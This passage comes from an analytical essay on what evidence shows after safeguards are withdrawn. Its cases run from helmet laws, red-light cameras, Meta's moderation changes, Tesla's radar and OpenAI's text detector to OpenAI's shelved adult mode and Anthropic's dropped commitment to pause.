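Connecting users directly to a crisis line is sensible because it leaves fewer steps between deciding to call and calling. The Koko trial supports a different improvement, asking what is holding the person back and responding to the answer. Neither supports letting a chatbot act as a counsellor for as long as the user likes. A long conversation might keep someone safe until help arrives, but it might also replace that help.

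If a model rarely gives harmful answers in a crisis, it can reasonably continue the conversation, keep offering to connect the user with help, and avoid discussing methods of suicide. If it often gives harmful answers, ending the chat after a clear referral may be safer, even though some users will feel abandoned. A company should therefore test its own product on long conversations with indirect signs of risk before choosing between these approaches.

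The case for keeping crisis referrals is stronger than the direct evidence that they help. A missed chance to prevent a suicide is irreversible, while an unnecessary referral usually just annoys the user for a moment. Nobody is likely to measure exactly how much it helps to give someone only a phone number, because a trial that withheld referrals from people in crisis would be unethical. Companies should keep referrals and change how they deliver them.

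The more useful missing study would give every user in crisis a referral and randomly assign what happens next: the chat ends, the chat continues, or the chatbot asks what is stopping them from calling. The main outcome should be whether users contact a crisis service, with later self-harm tracked as a safety check. If 10 per cent of people normally make contact, a trial would need about 5,100 in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent. If only 41 per cent answered the follow-up, as on Koko, it would have to start with about 12,400 in each group. Crisis lines could make a smaller trial possible by giving each group its own phone number and counting the calls, without identifying the callers.

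## What was observed after safeguards were withdrawn

Governments and companies often end a safeguard without running a trial first. Researchers can still learn from the withdrawal if it creates a natural experiment, a change that was not randomly assigned but still lets them compare those it affected with those it did not. Some of the best examples come from road safety, because police and hospitals keep recording injuries regardless of changes in the law. A technology company that withdraws a safeguard usually holds most of the data itself.

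### Michigan's helmet law

Michigan narrowed its motorcycle helmet requirement in April 2012 by exempting riders aged 21 and over who had enough medical insurance and some training or experience. Younger riders still had to wear helmets.

Patrick Carter and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the 12 months after the change with the 12 months before. Helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 93 to 71 per cent. Among injured riders in the state's trauma registry, the share with a head injury rose from 43 to 50 per cent. But the share of riders in crashes who died barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.2 per cent.

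The death figures are weak evidence that the change was harmless. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* cites an estimate that a helmet cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 37 per cent. If that is right, the fall in helmet use should have raised the death rate from 3.3 to about 3.7 per cent. Michigan has only a few thousand motorcycle crashes a year, so chance could easily hide a rise that small.

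The main weakness of the head-injury result is that it compares Michigan only with itself a year earlier. Anything else that changed in that year, such as the weather or the kind of people riding, could have contributed. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, dealt with this by comparing Michigan with four other states. It found that the average insurance payment for an injured rider rose 22 per cent more than the comparison predicted. That study had a different weakness, because the new law gave riders who wanted to go without a helmet a reason to buy more medical cover, and bigger policies can pay out more for the same injury.

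Most of the increase in motorcycle deaths after Pennsylvania weakened its helmet law in 2003 would probably have happened anyway. Deaths in the state rose by 53 per cent, from 134 in 2002 to 205 in 2005, but deaths across the country also rose by about 40 per cent over the same years.

Restoring a safeguard may not undo the harm caused by withdrawing it. Louisiana repealed its motorcycle helmet law in 1999 and reinstated it in 2004. *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* reports that deaths rose after the repeal, and that the fatality rate did not return to its old level once the law was back. Perhaps something other than the repeal had pushed deaths up, or perhaps some riders had lost the habit of wearing a helmet. Either way, a plan to withdraw a safeguard and restore it if harm rises shouldn't assume that harm will fall back to its earlier level.

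### Houston's red-light cameras

Houston's voters ended the city's red-light cameras in a 2010 referendum. The cameras photographed drivers who ran red lights so the city could fine them, which was intended to reduce side-impact crashes. But a driver who fears a fine may also brake hard at a yellow light and be hit from behind.

Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, used 12 years of police accident records to compare junctions that lost their cameras with junctions where nothing changed. They found no evidence that the cameras had reduced accidents or injuries overall. According to Gallagher, side-on collisions rose by 26 per cent after the cameras were removed, while all other collisions fell by 18 per cent. Some estimates suggested that injuries also fell after the removal, but injury accidents were too rare to be sure.

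The main threat to this finding is that the cameras may have affected the comparison junctions too. Drivers who did not know exactly where the cameras were might have been more careful all over the city. If so, removing the cameras would have made driving worse everywhere, and comparing one Houston junction with another would miss that effect.

Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*. Using seven years of data, they associated single cameras with almost 30 per cent fewer collisions. But they studied installation, and cities tend to install cameras where there has recently been a run of accidents. Accidents at such places often fall afterwards even if nobody does anything. The referendum ended the whole programme at once, whether accidents at a site had been rising or falling, so Gallagher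 and Fisher's study of it avoids much of this problem. Their result is therefore more convincing, though it covers only one city.

In the American Economic Association's summary of the study, Gallagher says that cameras could still work at junctions with many side-on collisions year after year, but would rather cities redesigned junctions, for instance as roundabouts.

The two cases probably differ because of how the safeguards work. A helmet protects the rider's head directly, and riders would have to become much less careful when wearing one to cancel out that protection. A camera works only by changing how drivers behave, and it changed their behaviour in a harmful way as well as a useful one. AI warnings and refusals that depend on users' reactions are more like the cameras, so a plausible explanation of how they help is not enough to predict what will happen without them.

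### Meta's automated detection

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced two changes that people often discuss as one. Its automated search for rule-breaking posts had covered potentially abusive or disturbing posts on almost any subject, and Meta would now limit it to illegal and severe violations. Meta would also end its partnership with independent fact-checkers in the United States, who reviewed posts that might be false. Meta's filters mostly screen what people write rather than what a chatbot produces, but they are AI and make the same two kinds of error.

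For less severe violations, Meta would now wait for a user to report a post. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also raised the thresholds of its filters and turned off those that made too many mistakes "while we focus on improving them". Turning them off was a full withdrawal because no validated safeguard replaced them. Meta would still automatically hide bullying from teenagers.

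Meta had good reason to worry about false alarms, because in December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten removals might be mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By the summer they had fallen by more than 75 per cent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

The digital rights group SMEX pointed out that a filter that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more accurate. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That alone could have halved the number of mistakes. A 75 per cent cut in mistakes suggests that the remaining removals also became more accurate, although the two sets of figures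 may not cover the same countries and rules. By mid-2026 about 9 per cent of removals on Facebook and 8 per cent on Instagram were mistakes worldwide (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026)). That is better than one or two in ten, but the error rate improved much less than the number of mistakes did.

Meta measures what its filters miss by estimating prevalence, the share of all views that are views of rule-breaking content. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in early 2025. Meta attributed the rise to a burst of sharing in March. An increase of 0.01 percentage points is 100,000 more views of bullying in every billion views. The estimate omits much bullying because Meta counts only what a reviewer can recognise without knowing the context.

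Violent and graphic content on Facebook increased more, as the table shows.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training for the reviewers who label the samples |
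| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes changes in how reviewers labelled samples, so the later figures may count content that the earlier ones did not. The difference between the first and last rows is therefore not enough to conclude that the policy tripled people's exposure to violence. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that AI would help to measure prevalence from then on, which makes long-term comparisons even harder.

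Two pieces of evidence are much stronger. Meta attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the rise. A company has little reason to admit this unless it is true. At the end of the year, the prevalence of violent content fell after Meta adjusted its detection. The filters had evidently been keeping some violent content from view, and Meta missed more of it when it reduced false alarms.

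The campaign group's own study produced more dramatic figures. It used AI models to sort nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of the House of Representatives. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after. But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* explains that the total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Meta had begun recommending political posts more actively at about the same time. As a share of all comments in the sample, abusive comments rose from about 1.1% to 1.4%.

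| Kind of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate became about 70 per cent more common per comment, but bullying did not become more common. The politicians still received far more of all three in total. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to withdrawing the filters, because the study had no comparison group and a new president took office in the same month. The software that sorted the comments was also right only about 79 per cent of the time.

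Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful speech that January, so some comments that would previously have counted as violations no longer did.

### Community Notes in place of fact-checkers

Under Meta's old American programme, independent organisations judged whether claims were true. Meta labelled posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. The replacement, Community Notes, copies a system on the social network X. Volunteers write a note giving context, other volunteers rate it, and the note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

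Meta began testing notes in March 2025. Three weeks later, the first notes appeared in public and the American fact-checking programme shut down, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta therefore had a substitute ready but had hardly tested it.

There is reasonable evidence that the old programme worked. A researcher from Sciences Po, a university in Paris, worked as a fact-checker at the news agency AFP for 18 months and collected data on 944 false or doubtful stories. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reports that stories the agency checked later reached fewer people than similar ones it left alone. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agency left some stories alone when nobody could find definite evidence against them.

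Notes can work too, once people see them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that in tests by X's own staff, users who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost a misleading post. But most notes are never shown. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, cites a study in which X published only 8.3 per cent of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another study found that 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Meta's publication rate in September 2025 was about 6 per cent.

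The delay and the need for agreement cause the most trouble in a crisis, when false stories spread fast and people are most divided. During the riots that followed a stabbing in Southport, England, in 2024, five prominent X accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

Evidence from X may not carry over to Facebook, and X's system has changed. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote about half of the notes that users could see on X. Meta has said it does not plan to allow AI contributors.

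Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* provides the best direct evidence on Meta's version. Its journalists looked up Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3 per cent of them. On X the figure was 20.5 per cent. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checkers' labels once did. Both statements can be true if volunteers mostly write notes on posts other than the ones fact-checkers would check. The number of notes would then be weak evidence of whether the old protection is still there.

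A "false" rating from fact-checkers both informed readers and reduced a post's reach, but a community note only informs readers. Notes also depend partly on the fact-checking programme they replaced. About one in twenty notes on X explicitly cites a fact-checking source, and the share is higher on sensitive topics (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025)). If fact-checkers lose their income from Meta and publish less, the volunteers who write notes will have less to cite.

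Nobody has measured how far false stories spread in the United States as a result of Meta dropping its fact-checkers. Even with good data, that effect would be hard to isolate, because Meta was also ending the automatic demotion of posts that its systems flagged as possibly breaking the rules (Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*).

By late 2026 Meta was proceeding more carefully abroad. In September it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Volunteers there write and rate notes that the public cannot see, while fact-checkers continue as before. Meta did this kind of shadow running for only three weeks in the United States. It hopes notes will eventually end the need for fact-checkers in Latin America but has given no date.

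Shadow running is useful only if somebody decides what result would count as success. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) complains that Meta has set no targets for the notes' publication rate, speed or coverage. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, who could lose contracts with Meta, but the complaint is fair. His comparison of 50,000 American notes with 49 million labels in the European Union is less fair, because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto every duplicate of a post, while each note covers a single post. The comparison does suggest that Meta should copy notes onto duplicates too.

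The Oversight Board (2026) asked Meta to review the American results before expanding, and said it had not yet received the criteria the company would use. It also urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Meta's position is unclear. In June 2026, Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) described notes as separate from its content moderation and not a replacement for it, but the September announcement presented them as the successor to fact-checking.

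### Tesla's removal of radar

In May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built for North America. Driver assistance in these cars would rely on cameras alone, though Tesla had not finished the software for every feature. It told buyers that Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, would temporarily be limited to 75 miles an hour and a longer following distance. Some cars might also arrive without Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, or without the emergency feature that steers a drifting car back into its lane.

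Safety raters reacted within days. NHTSA, the agency from the seat-belt case, stopped listing four of the new cars' features as meeting its standards, including forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Consumer Reports withdrew its top recommendation for the Model 3, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) planned to do the same. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the features were working and that NHTSA simply hadn't retested them. Even if that was true, the raters were right to act, because their earlier ratings were for cars with radar and they had no evidence about the new ones.

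The IIHS tested a camera-only Model 3 and gave its crash prevention the highest rating, and both organisations had restored their recommendations by about the end of June, after a short gap. In 2022 the European rating body Euro NCAP gave a camera-only Model Y 98 per cent for safety assistance. These results are good evidence that the cars could brake for an obstacle in a staged test.

Such tests provide much less evidence about false alarms, which make a car brake hard for no reason. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints to NHTSA about this "phantom braking" in the three months to the end of January 2022, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. In February NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 cars after 354 complaints in nine months.

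The timing of the phantom braking complaints fits the removal of radar, but the complaints cannot establish that the removal was the cause. Tesla had many more cars on the road by then and was changing their software every few weeks. Drivers are also more likely to complain about a fault after it has been in the news. Radar itself causes phantom braking, for instance when a bridge registers as an obstacle, so removing it may have prevented some cases and caused others.

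Tesla could have settled much of this by comparing how often cars built in April 2021 and cars built in June 2021 crashed or braked for no reason. The two groups were nearly identical except for the radar, and Tesla receives data from both, but its published safety figures do not separate them. In October 2022 it began removing the ultrasonic sensors that help with parking, and again it delivered cars with features missing until new software was ready.

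### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

OpenAI released a free tool in January 2023 that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. In OpenAI's own tests it recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

These error rates made the tool dangerous in classrooms, where many people wanted to use it. Suppose 20 of 100 students hand in essays written by AI. The detector would flag about five of those essays and about seven of the other 80, so most of the students it flagged would be innocent. OpenAI had warned users not to rely on it as their main evidence, but a teacher with a suspicious essay and no other evidence might well have relied on it anyway.

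OpenAI had no replacement ready for its detector and said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had developed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but had not released it, partly because users could remove it by having another model reword the text. That year Google watermarked text from its Gemini models and published the method for others to use. A watermark can identify only text from a model that applies it, so it covers less text than OpenAI's detector was meant to.

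Most of the demand shifted to other companies' detectors, which were not necessarily safer. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent as AI-written. OpenAI's withdrawal was still sensible, since a safeguard that is wrong most of the times it raises an alarm has little value. But a teacher who switched to one of these tools may have kept accusing innocent students, and nobody has measured how many did.

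### Comparing the withdrawals

| What ended | Substitute at the time | Who measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's helmet rule for most adults | None | University researchers and an insurers' institute |
| Houston's red-light cameras | None | Two economists, from police records |
| Meta's automated detection of milder violations | Reports from users | Meta, and a campaign group for comments to politicians |
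| Meta's American fact-checking | Community Notes, after three weeks of testing | Journalists, for posts that AFP had checked |
| Tesla's radar | Cameras, with some features limited | Safety raters, for staged tests |
| OpenAI's text detector | None | Nobody |

Having a substitute ready did not guarantee a good result. Meta had one for its fact-checkers, but it seldom covered the same posts. User reports were also a poor substitute for automated detection. They rose by about half a million in six months while automatic removals fell by almost 18 million, though some of the posts that stayed up were harmless. Houston and OpenAI had no substitute, but neither withdrawal seems to have done much harm, because the old safeguards had done little good.

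In several of these cases, an overall figure would have hidden the change. Houston's accident total did not show that one kind of collision had risen while others had fallen. Michigan's death rate did not show the head injuries, and Meta could truthfully say that prevalence was steady in most areas while violent content was rising. Reporting different harms separately, as in the Melbourne hospital trials, avoids this problem.

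The road studies are more trustworthy largely because the people who ended the safeguard did not control the records. Without outside work, the public would know how many notes Meta publishes but not that they miss nearly all the posts AFP debunked. Outsiders also discovered that medical disclaimers had disappeared. But they can study only what they can see, such as public posts and chatbot answers, and they cannot observe how often a Tesla brakes for no reason.

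A randomised withdrawal, like those in the hospital trials described earlier, would have answered most of the open questions about Meta. The company could have left the old filters on for a random tenth of American users and compared what they saw with what the rest saw over the same period. When it retrained its reviewers in 2025, the new labels would have applied equally to both groups.

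## How AI companies have decided

AI companies seldom run a trial before changing a safeguard, but announcements, leaks and court filings document a few of their decisions. Like medical case reports, which each describe a single patient, these records can show how something went wrong but not how often it does. Companies also choose what to disclose, so the known cases are not a fair sample. For example, researchers discovered the loss of medical disclaimers only by asking models from successive years the same questions.

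Companies also choose which reasons to give. A published reason is good evidence of what a company was willing to defend, but weaker evidence of why it acted. Embarrassing admissions and leaked figures deserve more weight.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults. Until then OpenAI had restricted such material for everyone. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He added that OpenAI had since managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", but gave no figures.

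The replacement safeguard was to be an age check. Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults" starting in December (Butts, *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift*). OpenAI later postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses, including the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the user's stated age. An adult the model misclassifies as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI said it would default to the safer version when unsure of someone's age, but gave no error rate.

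Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the system was at one point classing about 12 per cent of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate roughly 12 million of them would have counted as adults. Many of those 12 million would never have asked for erotica. The table assumes, for illustration, that one in ten would.

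| Minors classed as adults | Number each week | Number who would ask for erotica |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 100,000 |

OpenAI told the Journal that its age-prediction system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. Both claims may be true, but matching other companies' performance does not show that the system is accurate enough for adult mode. OpenAI had not published the error rate it would consider safe for launch, so outsiders could not tell whether the system had met it.

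The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a different figure, an error rate of about 10 per cent of users. The two numbers may measure different things. Most users are adults, so an error rate for all users mainly reflects adults mistakenly placed in the teenage version and is a poor measure of how many minors are mistaken for adults.

OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but it would then have wrongly restricted more adults. Suppose that 800 million adults also use ChatGPT, and that cutting the share of missed minors from 12 to 5 per cent would raise the share of adults wrongly restricted from 5 to 15 per cent. The company would then identify 7 million more minors and ask 80 million more adults for a selfie, or about 11 adults for each minor. That burden seems reasonable for a single check, though storing the selfies creates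 the same kind of risk as storing the identity documents that leaked from Discord's vendor.

It could also have offered erotica only to people who had proved their age. Errors in age prediction would then have mattered much less, because a teenager the model mistook for an adult would still have had to pass the check. Fewer people would also have had to send a selfie, because only those who wanted erotica would have needed to.

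The eight researchers and experts on OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed the plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT when the company briefed them in January. They warned that minors would find a way in and that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, a risk that better age checks would not have addressed. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

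The worry about dependence applies to adults as much as to teenagers. The general restriction may have been giving vulnerable adults some protection, which age prediction was never designed to replace. OpenAI was therefore proposing to replace the restriction for minors but remove it for adults without a substitute.

According to The Next Web, engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The restriction on all erotica had blocked these scenes too, so without it OpenAI would have needed a new filter that could tell permitted erotica from forbidden content.

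In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Staff had questioned whether the product fitted the company's mission, and investors thought it risked OpenAI's reputation for little gain, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the restrictions still applied and the project had no launch date.

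OpenAI eventually kept the old safeguard in force while research on a successor continued, as a cautious owner would have done from the start. Keeping the restriction did little harm, since adults who wanted erotica could find it elsewhere. OpenAI's mistake was to announce a date for lifting it before anyone knew whether the age check worked. How much the evidence influenced the outcome is less clear. OpenAI kept its plan after the advisers objected in January, and it made the final decision when investors were uneasy and the company was dropping side projects.

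### Age prediction after adult mode

OpenAI has also used age prediction to add a protection. On 18 August 2026, it launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for everyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system judges to be under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). A teenager whom the system misses gets the adult version, which he or she would have had anyway. The same error rate is therefore much easier to accept here than when age prediction is used to justify removing a protection.

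ChatGPT's system for detecting teenagers may still give parents false assurance. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, whose testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from adult accounts, dropping hints such as middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. The system relies partly on users' habits over time, and a week shows few of them. But a direct statement of age needs no long history, and ignoring it is a serious fault.

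The group had also tested teenagers' accounts before the launch, so it could compare the two versions. The new version of ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. Fowler does not say how many prompts this covers, so chance may explain some of the fall. OpenAI could have looked for such a fall before release by running the same prompts through both versions.

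### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company now has a list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry.

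Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change, including that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more. The results were unclear, and more powerful models had arrived before the work was finished.

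This ambiguity did limited damage to the old policy because Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway, as it did in May 2025. The thresholds did fail to persuade other companies and governments that the danger had arrived.

Slow government action was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be coordinating the response by the time models became much more dangerous. But it wrote that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

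The company also thought that no single firm could achieve the safeguards its own policy would eventually require. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Critics can reply that a promise to stop until safeguards are ready matters most when nobody can build them. Even if the highest level of security is impossible, that is not a reason against pausing for safeguards that a company could build but has not finished. In the seat-belt case, the government's objection to detachable belts did not justify dropping airbags. Similarly, Anthropic's objection more clearly supports narrowing the commitment to achievable safeguards than ending it.

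### The substitutes for a pause

Anthropic put forward three measures in place of the old commitment:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress in public.
- Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, explain what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work.
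- Outside experts review a Risk Report in certain circumstances. No model required this when the policy took effect, though Anthropic was already running pilots.

The company had written a similar document in 2025 and found that it clarified the risks for its own staff, which was some evidence that the reports would be useful. But it had no evidence that non-binding goals would influence its decisions as strongly as a threat to stop a release.

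Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on this one, defended the change in his own name. He argued that the policy was meant to push the company to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He said a voluntary pause had never been the main aim.

In his account, a requirement pushes a company hardest when it is ambitious but achievable. He doubts the filters against jailbreaks would have become so strong without the old policy, which made many teams cooperate on them. But Anthropic's leaders thought their models might cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to be ready by then without pausing or coming close to it. He feared that staff would chase unreachable targets and neglect useful work they could finish.

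Karnofsky also thought the old rule distorted the company's judgement. If finding a model dangerous means stopping work for years, the people assessing it have a strong reason to find it safe. He expected Risk Reports to be more honest because no automatic penalty follows from them.

This is a problem, but it affects every safeguard with serious consequences. A factory inspector who can close a plant faces pressure to pass it, and the usual remedy is to make the inspector independent, not to take away the power to close plants. Anthropic could have brought in the external reviewers first and kept the commitment while it learned whether the reviewers reduced the pressure.

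Karnofsky considered running the old and new arrangements together. He argued, fairly convincingly, that the roadmap was incompatible with the old policy, since teams need to know whether to aim for what is achievable or for whatever would make the risk very low. He conceded that the reports conflicted less with the old policy, and objected mainly to the distortion. Anthropic could therefore have published Risk Reports for a year while keeping the old commitment in force. By its own estimate, the next thresholds might have been up to two years away, although they might also have come much sooner.

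He wrote that it was an open question whether the roadmap would prove as powerful as the old commitments, and that "time will tell". The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic should have answered this question before it gave up the commitment.

Some critics also felt misled. Several recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding, and said people had chosen jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, though he wished the first version had not so strongly implied a unilateral promise.

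Other critics said that a promise the company could rewrite at any time was never a commitment. If they are right, the old policy gave false assurance, and ending it made the public better informed without making anyone less safe. But both Anthropic and Karnofsky credit the policy with the stronger filters, so it evidently influenced what the company did while its requirements were achievable. Nobody knows whether the company would have followed it when the only way to comply was to pause.

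### Later amendments

Anthropic has amended the policy three times since, according to its log (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. This is a weak safeguard, since every company can already do so. On 26 May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

A more substantial amendment on 29 April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The change makes the reviews harder for managers to avoid or steer, but it came two months after the commitment ended.

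In early April the company also reported that it had met two goals on its roadmap. One was to launch some unconventional security research projects, and the company then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Starting a project is easy, so meeting that goal is weak evidence that the roadmap leads the company to do difficult work. A missed deadline would be a better test, because it would show whether anything happens when the company falls short.

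Anthropic has promised that its Risk Reports will describe any gap between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. The reports could supply better evidence if they also stated whether the commitment in the old policy would have blocked the latest model. Similarly, a company can turn off a filter's blocking and still record what it would have blocked.

### A wider retreat from pausing

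The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for action on extreme risks from AI, and its seven reviewers include well-known advocates of caution, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. This is a reason to treat the index's grades with some care. The finding about pledges is less affected because anyone can compare the old and new documents, though people may disagree about how firm the original wording was.

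One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI's current framework is from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind and Meta updated theirs in April 2026, two months after it, but that does not prove they were following Anthropic. Anthropic takes credit for the similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after its first one in 2023, and if companies do copy each other's promises, it is reasonable to suspect that they also copy decisions to weaken them.

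A company can weaken its safeguards and still rank above its competitors. The same panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B minus, the highest grade among the nine companies, and praised the outside reviews of Risk Reports. Four of the other companies had published no framework.

The Future of Life Institute nevertheless advised Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". This advice and the complaints about version 3.0 are good evidence that the decision reduced trust in Anthropic among people who follow AI safety closely, but they cannot show whether the decision made an accident more likely.

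### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. OpenAI says that before using the clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar clause. The institute's reviewers found that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, whether the company even considers a pause depends on what competitors do.

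Supporters argue that without such a clause, a careful company would stop while careless ones carried on. They say the world would be no safer, and the careful company would lose its influence over how others build AI. Karnofsky added that pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. If criminals can get the same instructions from a rival's unfiltered model, a filter may just send them there and prevent little harm, in which case the argument for keeping an expensive filter is weak. A cheap filter is still worth keeping because some criminals would not bother to switch, and Anthropic's latest design costs very little to run.

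Harms from a company's own system are different, because a rival's carelessness does not make them less likely. Suppose a powerful AI agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with strong safeguards and a 2 per cent chance with weak ones. If one company has weak safeguards and the other strong ones, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3 per cent. If the second company lowers its safeguards to match, the chance rises to about 4 per cent, and the first company's behaviour does not justify that increase.

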